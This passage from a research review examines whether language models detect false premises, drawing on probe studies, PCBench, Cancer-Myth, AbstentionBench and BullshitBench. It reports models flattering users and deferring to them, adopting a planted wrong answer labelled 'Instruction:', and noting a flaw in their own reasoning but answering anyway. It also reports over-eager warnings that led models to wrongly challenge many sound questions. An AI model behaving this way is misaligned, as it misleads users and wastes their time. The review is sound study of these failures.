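| Confidence in the answer, read by a trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words in the question, without any language model | 0.59 |
| Hidden states, with a probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Hidden states, with a probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
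| Hidden states, with the difference between CREPE averages | 0.74–0.78 |

The models' confidence was almost useless for detecting false premises, because they answered questions with false presuppositions about as fluently as sound ones. Asking the models directly whether a premise was sound helped somewhat, but they rated nearly every premise as sound. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.84. Probes of the models' hidden states detected false premises better than any of the models' own judgements. They also did better than the words alone, so they picked up more than the presence of particular words.

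This comparison favours methods that read hidden states, because the two best scores come from methods that learned from labelled CREPE questions, while the models were asked about premises without such examples. A probe trained only on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, and four of the five models scored 0.64 to 0.67 when asked directly. For those four, reading hidden states has almost no advantage without labelled examples of the same kind of question.

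### What a moderate AUROC says about knowing

A model could get an AUROC of 0.78 if it firmly recognised some false presuppositions and had no evidence about the rest, or if it had weak evidence about all of them. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model recognises 78% of false presuppositions.

A probe can also detect something that merely tends to accompany false presuppositions. For example, questions about events that never happened might often combine two subjects that rarely appear together. A probe could detect that combination even if the model had no information about the event. The test on individual words wouldn't rule this out, because each word could be ordinary. A low score wouldn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge either, because these probes find only information that a weighted sum can extract, and some of CREPE's labels are open to dispute.

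Wagner set a threshold meant to keep a model from answering more than 15% of the questions with false presuppositions. For the four models that passed his statistical test for this limit, the threshold let through only 9% to 25% of the sound questions, so a model that followed it would refuse to answer most reasonable questions.

Results on newer models are similarly mixed. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on six open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. A probe trained on one set of maths problems with missing information also worked on another, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97. Probes trained to detect passages that don't contain the answer transferred between two datasets nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. But the researchers couldn't establish whether different kinds of unanswerable question share one signal, because the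 answer changed with the layer they examined and with their correction for wording.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

Information in a model's hidden state may have no effect on its answer. Researchers test for an effect by changing the hidden state while the model is running. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) did this with two models answering questions from a passage. They computed the average difference between hidden states for questions that the passage answered and questions that it didn't. When they added this difference strongly enough, the models declined to answer in 96% of cases. Removing it made the models more likely to answer, even when the passage lacked the information.

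This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but it is less clear what the direction represents. The prompt told the models to write "unanswerable" when the passage was insufficient, and the researchers chose the direction that most increased the probability of that word. The direction might therefore represent a tendency to give this reply as much as a recognition that information is missing. It also partly transferred to CREPE, which suggests that it isn't limited to missing passages.

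Davide and Collovà ran a similar test on 25 of Minerva's wrong answers. They removed the direction associated with the false name, such as "London", from the hidden states in the later layers. Human annotators who didn't know which answers came from this change judged that 11 became correct and three became worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. In some of these cases, the false name in the prompt evidently kept Minerva from giving the right answer.

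They also trained a probe that distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction corrected none of the 25 answers. They conclude that a model can represent information without using it to produce an answer. The experiment is a weak test of that claim. If the direction indicates that a premise is false, removing it should make the model less likely to notice the problem, so there was little reason to expect corrections. They also removed the direction from layers after the one where the probe worked best, so any influence it had may already have taken effect.

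Their other internal evidence has a similar weakness. For 25 of Minerva's 29 wrong answers, they found the right name among the ten words the hidden states pointed to most strongly. But the phrase "capital of France" may bring up "Paris" whether or not the model detects that London is wrong. The finding shows that the right name was available, but not that the model had detected a conflict.

### Using a probe to decide when to check

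Models tested on PCBench challenged far more flawed premises when told to check, but that test did not show how often they also challenged sound ones. Wagner measured this for two small models on CREPE, using 120 questions with false presuppositions and 120 sound questions, none of them used to train the probe. One prompt asked for an answer, and another also told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

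Without the instruction, neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Qwen2.5-7B explicitly challenged any premise. With it, Llama challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one answer it wrongly claimed that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen challenged sound questions slightly more often than flawed ones.

Wagner then added the instruction to the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspicious and used the ordinary prompt for the rest. For comparison, he also added the instruction to a random 35% of questions. The last column of the table gives the precision calculated for CREPE's natural mix, in which about one question in four has a false presupposition.

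| Questions that came with the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B: false premises and sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises and sound questions challenged | Precision for Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | no challenges to count |
| All | 74%, 57% | 76%, 78% | 30%, 25% |
| A random 35% | 26%, 20% | 27%, 27% | 30%, 25% |
| The 35% chosen by the probe | 42%, 14% | 41%, 16% | 50%, 46% |

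The probe made the challenges more selective but left more than half of the false premises unchallenged. Wagner writes that the probe roughly triples precision, but this doesn't follow from his figures. In his balanced test, Llama's precision rose from 56% to 75%.

A model can also challenge a question but misidentify the mistake. When every question came with the instruction, Llama correctly challenged only 47% of the flawed questions and Qwen 61%, according to an automatic comparison with CREPE's corrections. The true shares may be higher, because this comparison misses some good answers that use different words.

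Kamiński and colleagues had less success using a probe as a gate. On single questions, their gate beat ordinary answering but did worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure. In conversations where the user revealed the task bit by bit, the gate detected missing information far better than chance but didn't reliably improve the final results, mainly because the models made poor use of the clarifications they received.

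The two small models on CREPE objected much more often when told to check, but their objections were poorly targeted. Kamas and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they put key words in capitals for students. On questions like CREPE's, a model that doesn't object may have only a vague signal that something is wrong. Minerva's problem is different, since it could usually name the capital of France when asked.

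### Accommodation

One explanation for Minerva's behaviour is accommodation, the habit of letting a presupposition pass. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the term in a 1979 paper, *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. If someone says "I'm late because I had to take my sister to the airport", listeners who didn't know about a sister could object, but conversation would be slow if people questioned every background assumption. Models learn from text written by people who follow this convention.

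Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, use the idea of accommodation to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Epistemic vigilance is how people keep track of whether a source deserves to be believed. On this account, a model that accommodates without enough vigilance will continue from a user's assumption as a polite listener would, even when it has good reason not to.

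Accommodation predicts that a model will accept a falsehood more often when the question treats it as background than when the question asks about it directly. The results from Minerva fit this prediction, subject to the problem with the questions. The results from Dutta and colleagues also fit. They first had models judge each scene directly, then presented the same scene as background to a remark about the user's taste in films.

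Other results are harder to explain by accommodation. PCBench's inserted premises are mostly plain statements, yet models usually failed to challenge them. Models may accommodate everything in a maths problem because exams conventionally expect this, but this broader account no longer predicts a difference between stating a falsehood and presupposing it. Accommodation alone also cannot explain why Gemini accepted most of its own false scenes and Claude almost none, since both presumably learned the same conversational habits from human text.

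### Deference to the user

A model might go along with a false premise because the user appears to believe it. If so, it should accept the premise more often when the user insists, shows a personal interest or claims support from others.

The experiment that gave the film study its title looks like evidence for this. A user discussed a film with a model and then asked, "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" If the model didn't confirm such a scene, the user said they meant the one with an explicit reference to Hitler. GPT-5 confirmed a scene in 46.1% of films after the first question, and in 67.9% when confirmations after the follow-up are included. The researchers estimate that only 11.6% of the films mention Hitler. Claude Opus 4 confirmed a scene in 9.2%, which suggests that it overlooked or denied a few real references.

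The increase after the second question doesn't prove that insistence persuades a model. The second figure includes every film counted in the first, so it could only go up, and some models might have confirmed a scene on a second attempt without any pressure. Repeating the first question in a new session would help to separate the effect of insistence from that of a second attempt. Dutta and colleagues also found that Gemini and DeepSeek often praised the user for choosing an invented scene. This makes deference to the user plausible, but the study didn't test claims made by anyone else.

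Minerva's results suggest that deference is not the main cause of its errors. Prompts that cited an invented source or appealed to consensus put pressure on the model to agree, but they produced only three and four errors respectively, compared with 18 for a quiet presupposition. However, Minerva is one small model, and the films show that models differ greatly in how readily they agree with a user.

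### The label on a claim

A prompt often labels its parts as instructions, examples or reference material. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested whether such a label affects how a model treats a false claim. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from a demanding general exam and, before each one, they added a sentence naming a wrong option as the answer. The sentence stayed the same across conditions while its label changed. The table shows how often four models chose that wrong option and how accurate they were without the added sentence.

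| Model | Accuracy without the false claim | Wrong option chosen, no label | Wrong option chosen, "Instruction:" | Wrong option chosen, "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5's two rates imply that it answered at least 81% of these questions correctly without the false claim and incorrectly when the claim was labeled "Instruction:". It had the knowledge to answer them, but the one-word label had a large influence on whether it used that knowledge.

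The person who supplied the claim didn't change either, so a general tendency to agree with users can't explain the difference between labels. A better explanation is that models respond to what a piece of text seems to be for. People don't normally treat an example as the answer to the question they've been asked. GPT-5.5 chose the wrong option 82.6% of the time when the claim was labelled "Reference:", but 28.2% of the time when the researchers put the labelled claim inside an example. It evidently responded to how the labels were arranged as well as to the individual words.

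A model may choose the wrong option without believing the claim. "Instruction: The answer is (B)" can be read as an order to write B, and the prompt asked for only a letter, so the model couldn't object. "Reference:" is harder to read as an order, but GPT-5.5 still chose the wrong option 80.2% of the time with that label in the main test. The label doesn't need to convey authority either, since Llama chose the wrong option most often, 88.4% of the time, when the label was "Zorple:", a word Zhu and colleagues made up. The most consistent result is that the label "Example:" makes models less likely to choose the wrong option.

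The effect almost vanished on school arithmetic, where models given a wrong solution or hint usually ignored it and did the calculation themselves. In PCBench, which includes arithmetic of the same level, models often worked with the false premise. This is probably because a model can replace a wrong final answer with its own result, but it needs the figures in the problem to calculate anything. A false premise in a task prompt is usually one of those figures, and it often appears among the instructions, which a model has most reason to act on.

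### Training that rewards answering

After a model learns to predict text, its makers usually train it further to be a useful assistant. People, or a separate model that imitates their preferences, compare possible answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the judges tend to prefer a complete answer to one that disputes the question, the model will learn to answer. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI's Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse*, the researcher James Zou makes the related argument that most models are trained to please users, which may make them averse to challenging incorrect beliefs. The article doesn't test his interpretation with an experiment on false premises.

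Training models to give pleasing answers could make them defer to the user, but rewarding them for answering also predicts failures when there is no user belief to defer to. For example, if a maths problem contains two conflicting figures, a model trained to produce a final answer has an incentive to choose one and continue. This explanation also predicts that models will object more when told that objections are welcome. They did so in PCBench, where o4-mini showed the largest increase. Accommodation predicts an increase too, because an instruction to check the premises draws attention to them, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

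Differences between companies' models are better evidence that training matters. Gemini and Claude judged their own film statements about equally well but behaved very differently in conversation. On BullshitBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected far more nonsense than Claude Opus 4.1 had, and conversational habits in human text can't have changed much between those releases. But the companies don't publish enough about their training to show which part was responsible, and the models also differ in other ways.

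Minerva's training is better documented. Its makers trained it mostly on English examples of instructions and answers, and a single English-centred model judged its answers in the final stage. According to Davide and Collovà, nothing in the documented safety training deals with false premises. They hypothesize that Minerva's later training taught it to accept a prompt's premises.

They also describe an experiment that could test it but that they had not yet run. Minerva's makers have released the version of the model that precedes its training to follow instructions. If that version rejects the presupposed falsehoods more often, the later training probably caused the problem. If it accepts them just as often, the model already had this tendency after learning to predict text, as one would expect from accommodation.

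## Can instructions, longer reasoning or training make a single context more alert?

A company can retrain its model, but someone who only uses the model can make it more alert within one context by adding an instruction to look for false premises or by letting it reason for longer. The instruction takes less computation. In PCBench, it more than doubled the share of flawed problems that models challenged, but its effect on the benchmark's sound problems is unknown.

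### Warnings in the prompt

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with questions of the kind that cancer patients ask. In an earlier version of the study (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three cancer specialists rated answers to 25 questions from the website of CancerCare, a support organisation, without knowing who had written them. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5 and the organisation's social workers 3.20. But physicians noticed that the models often did not correct a patient's misconception, and this observation led to the project. In one example, someone asked what to expect for their 70-year-old mother, whose companions had told her that she would get no treatment because her lymphoma was advanced. The model described palliative care, although doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it.

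To test this weakness on a larger scale, the researchers collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and had language models write patient questions that assume the myths are true. A model then answered each question in a separate call, and the researchers normally included a question only if the answer failed to recognise the misconception. This produced 1,692 questions, of which physicians reviewed 888 and kept 585.

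Nearly every question was selected because it had already misled GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores therefore measure how models handle questions known to mislead them, not how often they accept the misconceptions of ordinary patients. In the 2025 version, the best model corrected 27.2% of the false presuppositions. In the 2026 version, none of the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected more than 43%.

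The 2026 version added 150 control questions that physicians had confirmed contained no false presupposition. The researchers then added warnings to the prompt and improved the wording with GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser. The warnings raised accuracy on the flawed questions to as much as 80%, but they also led to wrong objections on 41% of the sound questions and lowered performance on other medical tests by a relative 10% (for example, from 80% to 72%).

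Suppose patients ask 1,000 questions and a quarter contain a false presupposition, about the same share as in CREPE's questions from Reddit. With the optimised warning, the model would rightly challenge 200 of the 250 flawed questions and wrongly challenge about 308 of the 750 sound ones. Only 200 of its 508 challenges would be justified, a precision of about 39%. If only one question in 20 were flawed, the model would make 40 justified challenges and 390 wrong ones, and precision would drop to 9%.

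This calculation assumes that both published figures can be read as rates, with the model challenging 80% of flawed questions and 41% of sound ones. It also assumes that ordinary misconceptions are as hard to catch as the selected ones. If they are easier, the model would catch more than 200, but even if it caught all 250, it would still make more wrong challenges than right ones. At a detection rate of 80%, right challenges would outnumber wrong ones only if the false-challenge rate fell below 27%.

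Wrong challenges matter in this setting because a patient may act on them. The physicians threw out some of the generated questions because the proposed correction was that surgery is not the only option, when the patient in the question was already undergoing surgery that doctors had chosen. A model looking for myths could easily make the same wrong correction with a real patient.

Small models also wrongly challenge sound questions. Under a similar instruction, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 57% of them. Without knowing how often models wrongly challenged the control questions before the warning in *Cancer-Myth*, we can't say whether the warning also made them better at telling flawed questions from sound ones.

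### When an instruction to verify makes things worse

Some instructions make a model more likely to accept the user's mistake. Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026) summarises a preprint by Jeong, Kim, Park and Lee about users who already have an opinion, such as patients who have diagnosed themselves. The test has 1,430 multiple-choice medical questions and 294 mathematics problems that require a written answer. The researchers ran it on ten downloadable models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, under 13 prompt conditions.

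The conditions separate a user's wrong answer from the faulty reasoning behind it. In seven of the ten models, the two together lowered accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if a wrong answer alone lowered accuracy by 20 points and faulty reasoning alone lowered it by 15, both together would lower it by less than 35. According to the summary, a defence may therefore need to neutralise only one of them.

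The researchers then tried telling the models to verify the reasoning first, as a defence. Some models recovered, others did not change, and four of the ten did worse. The summary links this to reasoning capacity more than to size, and suggests that a weak model uses the extra steps to rationalise the user's mistake. This is plausible, because a model that restates a faulty argument to check it, and misses the fault, has added a second copy of the argument to its context.

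Four models out of ten is weak evidence for a general rule, and the count doesn't show how much accuracy each model lost. Most questions were multiple-choice, so the test mainly measured whether models resisted a wrong option. Models had little chance to explain the user's error, as some might have done in a free answer.

The models adopted the user's wrong answer 78% of the time when it was a common mistake, and 39% of the time when it was less plausible. Models probably choose common wrong answers more often even when no user suggests them, which may explain part of this difference. Still, the difference suggests that testing a guard instruction only on far-fetched errors would overstate how well it works.

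### More reasoning about problems with a missing premise

Longer written reasoning might help by giving a model more room to notice that a problem doesn't add up. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, using mathematics problems that lack an essential premise. By their definition, a complete problem has exactly one valid answer, and removing an essential premise leaves it with none or several.

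They made such problems in three ways. For 50 formulas, such as ln(*a* + *b*), they asked for the value without saying what the letters stand for. For 300 elementary problems, they attached the question from one problem to the text of another, so a story about Paco's cookies is followed by a question about how many pencils "she" has. For 582 school problems from GSM8K and 58 competition problems, they removed a necessary condition. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

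They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The table shows results for the GSM8K problems. The first two columns of figures give the average response length in tokens, including the reasoning.

| Model | Length, sound problem | Length, premise missing | Declined when premise missing | Declined when sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
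| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% | 0.5% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 0.3% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 0.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 times as much as GPT-4o about the flawed problems but caught about a third as many. On the formula problems, where it is obvious that information is missing, GPT-4o declined to answer 70% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 6%. When asked only for the value of *a*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

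These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1.1-32B allow a closer comparison because s1.1 is a reasoning model made by training Qwen further. Qwen declined 44.0% of the GSM8K problems with a missing premise, while s1.1 declined 16.0%. On the problems with swapped questions, the rate was 98.3% for Qwen and 57.0% for s1.1. Both declined 15.4% of the competition problems.

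However, o1 is also a reasoning model and has the highest detection rate in the table, so long reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model worse at detecting false premises. The effect seems to depend on how developers train the model to reason.

The last column of the table shows that all six models rarely declined a sound problem. If one problem in 20 lacked a premise, GPT-4o's two rates would give a precision of 83%, compared with 9% for the optimised warning in *Cancer-Myth*. But the tasks are very different, and confirming that a short arithmetic problem is complete is much easier than confirming that a patient's beliefs are all true. Even within mathematics, harder problems make it harder to object only to the flawed ones. Gemma-2-27B caught the most flaws in the competition problems, 38.5%, but also declined 11.5% of the sound ones.

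### The same pattern beyond mathematics

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a broader test, gives similar results. It combines 20 sets of questions and was run on 20 models. More than 35,000 of the questions have no definite answer, and answerable ones are included to measure needless caution. The unanswerable questions cover six situations, including false premises, outdated facts and missing details. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight.

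Abstention in this study means not answering the question directly, which includes saying "I don't know", adding a caveat or pointing out what makes the question unanswerable. This is a looser standard than challenging the premise, since a vague expression of doubt would count. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether responses abstained, and its judgments matched human labels for 88% of a sample.

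To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with the models they came from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of such training. Allowing these models more tokens for reasoning made them more accurate on ordinary reasoning problems but generally reduced abstention further.

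Larger models were not reliably better either. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained at almost the same average rate. A carefully written system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) raised the abstention rate, but the researchers doubt that it gives models a new ability to reason about uncertainty.

The two studies share some weaknesses. Both used reasoning models from early 2025 or before, and both compared only a few pairs of models that differed mainly in reasoning training. They are also not fully independent, because both include s1.1.

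### One model at different reasoning settings

BullshitBench offers a more recent comparison, since many current models let users turn reasoning on or off or adjust its amount. Comparing the same model at different settings removes most other differences. Arena reports that turning reasoning on lowered the rate of clear pushback in several model families. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, so it uses a larger reasoning budget to build an answer rather than question the task.

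Arena's chart of these losses shows only the models that did worse, which makes the effect look more general than it is. Ashita Orbis counted 25 pairs of settings in an earlier snapshot of the data. Reasoning improved the score in eight, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in six. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, reasoning raised scores by an average of 0.043 for Anthropic's models and lowered them by 0.088 for OpenAI's and 0.273 for those from Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. Apart from Moonshot's, these changes are tiny compared with the differences between companies.

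Orbis argues that the losses come from the scoring. The judges have to decide whether the answer outweighs the objection, so a longer answer can obscure a good objection. Reasoning tends to make answers longer, adding 155 characters on average for models other than Claude, though it shortened Claude's by 47. Scores also tended to fall when answers got longer.

This explanation is weaker than it looks, because an extra 155 characters is about 4% of a typical answer from these models, which is hardly enough to obscure anything. Accepting a nonsensical question could also be what makes the answer longer, since the model then has more to write about.

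Orbis' own example suggests this. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro rejected a nonsensical legal question, writing that there was "zero attributable elasticity". With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and built an answer from theories of signalling and the psychology of litigation. Orbis thinks the second answer shows a deeper understanding. But that answer would still leave the user believing that the question made sense, so all three judges had good reason to give it zero.

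### Flaws that the reasoning notes and the answer omits

Reasoning might fail to help because the model never finds the flaw, or because it finds the flaw and answers anyway. The written reasoning gives some evidence for the second possibility. Fan and colleagues report that reasoning models often identify a missing premise early but don't settle on that conclusion. They return to the question, revise their interpretation, guess at what the user meant and start again, which accounts for much of the extra length of their responses.

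Kirichenko and colleagues also found that some models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning, then made up the missing detail and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally tell whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. DeepSeek-R1 did much the same on the PCBench problem about the skein of yarn.

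People often leave details out of their questions, and a listener who fills a small gap is being helpful. If someone asks how far James runs in a week and mentions three sprints of 60 metres but not how often he runs, a model could assume one session and say so, which would let the user correct the assumption. The answers that Kirichenko and colleagues describe are faulty because the model supplies the missing detail and presents the result as settled.

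In these cases, the model has already found the false premise by reasoning, so the remedy is to train it to include that finding in its answer, not to have it reason for longer.

### What ordinary training does

Davide and Collovà suggested comparing Minerva before and after its training to follow instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar comparison on another model family, Tülu 3, whose makers have released a version from after each stage of training. Training starts from a version of Llama 3.1 that has only learned to predict text. The model then imitates good answers, learns from people's preferences between answers, and finally receives rewards for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions.

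Over the three training stages combined, Tülu became more accurate and abstained more often when it should. This is some evidence against the idea that such training generally teaches models to accept whatever is in a prompt. But the gain may be partly superficial, because a model trained only to predict text is bad at answering any kind of question, even with "I don't know".

The improvement did not extend to questions whose context lacks a necessary detail. The final stage reduced abstention, probably because abstaining is never rewarded when every training problem has a correct answer. Kirichenko and colleagues propose adding problems without a definite answer to this stage so that a model can also be rewarded for abstaining.

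### Training on false premises directly

Researchers have also trained models on false premises, building on FalseQA, a set of false-premise questions that Hu, Luo and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), FalseQA showed that language models had some ability to recognise false premises but often failed to refute them explicitly. Their performance depended heavily on whether the prompt guided them.

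Li, Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on examples generated by other models. One model picked out a fact from a photograph, such as the colour of a bus, and wrote a short caption that included it. Another wrote a question that mentioned the fact in passing but was about something else, and made a flawed version by replacing the fact with a false one. For a photograph of a red bus, the sound question might be "Where has the red bus stopped?" and the flawed one "Where has the green bus stopped?" The examples cover 13 types of premise, from colours and numbers to common sense.

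The model first learned by imitating example answers, which analyse the premise and point out any error. It then went through reinforcement learning with a method known as GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each receives a reward *r*. The method converts the reward into a score relative to the group:

score = (*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

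Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Suppose the model answers the question about the green bus four times. If one answer challenges the colour and gets a reward of 1, and the other three accept it and get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The answer that challenges the colour then scores +1.73, and the others score −0.58 each. If all four answers accept the false colour, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. This is a good reason to begin with imitation.

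The rewards cover the answer's format, its correctness and the quality of the reasoning. Another language model judges the reasoning by checking whether it is coherent and supports the conclusion. A model that notes a false premise in its reasoning but ignores it in its answer would lose reward, so the method targets the gap that Fan and Kirichenko found.

On the researchers' own test, the trained model judged 79.5% of questions correctly, compared with 75.9% for the original model. It was right 86.2% of the time when it called a question flawed (up from 84.0%) and 74.9% of the time when it called one sound (up from 70.9%).

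If the first measure is overall accuracy, these figures imply that about half of the test questions were flawed. They also imply that training raised the detection rate from about 64% to 70%, while the false-challenge rate went from about 12% to 11%. The gain is modest, but unlike the gain from the warnings in *Cancer-Myth*, it did not come from objecting more readily. Even so, if only one question in 20 were flawed, the trained model's precision would be about 25%, up from 22%.

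It is less clear whether the gain would carry over to other kinds of flaw. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points for premises about what is visible, relations between things, and inference. But the training examples covered all three, and the same automatic process produced both the examples and the test, so the model may have learned something about how that process writes false premises. The comparison model had no training on the task at all, so some of the improvement could also come from familiarity with the expected form of answer. A stronger test would train a model on premises about, for example, colours and locations, then measure both rates on invented concepts or contradictory instructions.

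Claude's results on BullshitBench suggest that training can have a much larger effect, although the test has no questions with sound premises. Orbis connects the results with Anthropic's published guidelines, in which the company asks Claude to be honest even when people won't like what they hear.

Training on another model's answers doesn't necessarily pass on this behaviour. According to Orbis, Anthropic has reported that the makers of Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek trained on large numbers of exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million in MiniMax's case. Their models averaged 0.646 on the benchmark's scale, about the same as the 0.656 of models with no known link to Claude and less than half of Claude's 1.352. The exchanges may have contained few questions with false premises to learn from. Overthinking seems to spread more easily. Fan and colleagues found that models pick it up when they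 train on the answers of reasoning models.

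## What can a single context not detect, however good the model?

Better training can make a model challenge more of the false premises it can detect, but no amount of training helps when neither the prompt nor anything the model has learned indicates whether a premise is true. Models also have processing limits, where the evidence is available but the way they read and write makes it hard to use. Written reasoning can reduce most of these processing limits.

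### One prompt, two possible situations

In the earlier example, a user writes, "The contract ends on 3 March; draft the notice of termination." The signed contract may end on that date, or it may end on 31 March and the user has dropped a digit. The prompt is the same in both cases, and the model has never seen the contract.

The probability of each possible answer depends only on the context and the model's trained weights. Both are the same whether the date is right or wrong, so the model is equally likely to challenge the date in either case. If it does so 30% of the time when the date is wrong, it also does so 30% of the time when the date is right. Over many such prompts, its detection rate equals its false-challenge rate and its AUROC is 0.5. This is true for a model of any size and any rule for deciding when to object.

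Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows the same thing:

P(wrong | evidence) = P(evidence | wrong) × P(wrong) / [P(evidence | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(evidence | right) × P(right)]

Suppose users get one contract date in 20 wrong, so P(wrong) is 5%. If the evidence is equally likely whether the date is right or wrong, its likelihood cancels out of the formula and the probability stays at 5%. The table uses made-up figures to compare this with two cases in which the evidence helps the model judge whether the date is right.

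| What the model has besides the user's sentence | Chance of this evidence if the date is wrong | Chance of this evidence if the date is right | Probability that the date is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | the same | the same | 5% |
| Knowledge that contracts usually end on the last day of a month, which 3 March is not | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| A copy of the contract that gives 31 March | 99% | 1% | 84% |

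The last row does not take into account the clue about the end of the month, and its 1% allows for the possibility that a later amendment moved the date to 3 March.

The argument therefore holds strictly only when training provides no relevant information, and general knowledge often provides a little. A 14% probability that the date is wrong doesn't justify telling the user it is wrong, but it is a reason to ask.

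A model could also ask users to confirm every contract date. If one date in 20 is wrong, 95% of these requests would be unnecessary, but they might still be worthwhile because a notice with the wrong date can be expensive. Asking about every date isn't detection, though, because the model treats right and wrong dates alike.

### Noticing that evidence is missing

A model can tell that a contract mentioned in its prompt is missing from its context, even if it can't tell whether a date in the prompt is wrong. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between an answer that is grounded, meaning supported by the supplied evidence, and one that is true. Comparing an answer with the evidence can show whether it is grounded, but not whether it is true. An answer that repeats an error in the evidence is grounded but false, while one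 that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital is ungrounded if the evidence doesn't mention it.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested whether models point out unsupported premises. The test added an invented premise to questions about school word problems, with 150 questions per condition. Some premises supplied a number the model could use, such as the price Jones charges per item. Others were irrelevant to the calculation, such as that Jones was born in Ohio.

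All four models, which have roughly 2 to 26 billion parameters, were less likely to call a question unanswerable when the premise was usable. For premises about a person in the problem, the rate fell from 85% to 55% for the smallest model and from 91% to 79% for the largest. When the premise gave only Jones's birthplace, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise gave a price of $3, the model multiplied it by 14 and answered 42 without comment.

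The second answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The question can be answered if you accept the price, people often ask others to assume something, and none of the main prompts told the models to reject unsupported premises. But Madiraju also found a clearer error. Some answers to questions about a passage on the Normans attributed the invented figure to the passage itself, even though the passage was in the context and gave the model all the evidence it needed to avoid this.

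### Why more computation adds no evidence

The contract example illustrates a general result in information theory called the data processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A on average. Let F be whether the premise is false, X the prompt together with the model's weights, and Z anything the model computes from them, such as a hidden state, a long chain of reasoning or a final verdict. Then:

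I(F; Z) ≤ I(F; X)

Nothing a model computes from its prompt and weights can carry more information about a premise than they already do. If a contract date in the prompt has a 5% chance of being wrong, and neither the prompt nor the weights carry any information about whether it is, the uncertainty is about 0.29 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit), and it stays the same after a thousand pages of reasoning. Choosing some of the words at random doesn't help either, because the random choices have no connection to the contract.

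The inequality limits what a model could learn from its evidence, but a model may learn less than that limit. For example, the prompt for the library puzzle contains both figures for the German books, which is all a model needs to find the contradiction. A model that misses it has failed to use information in the prompt.

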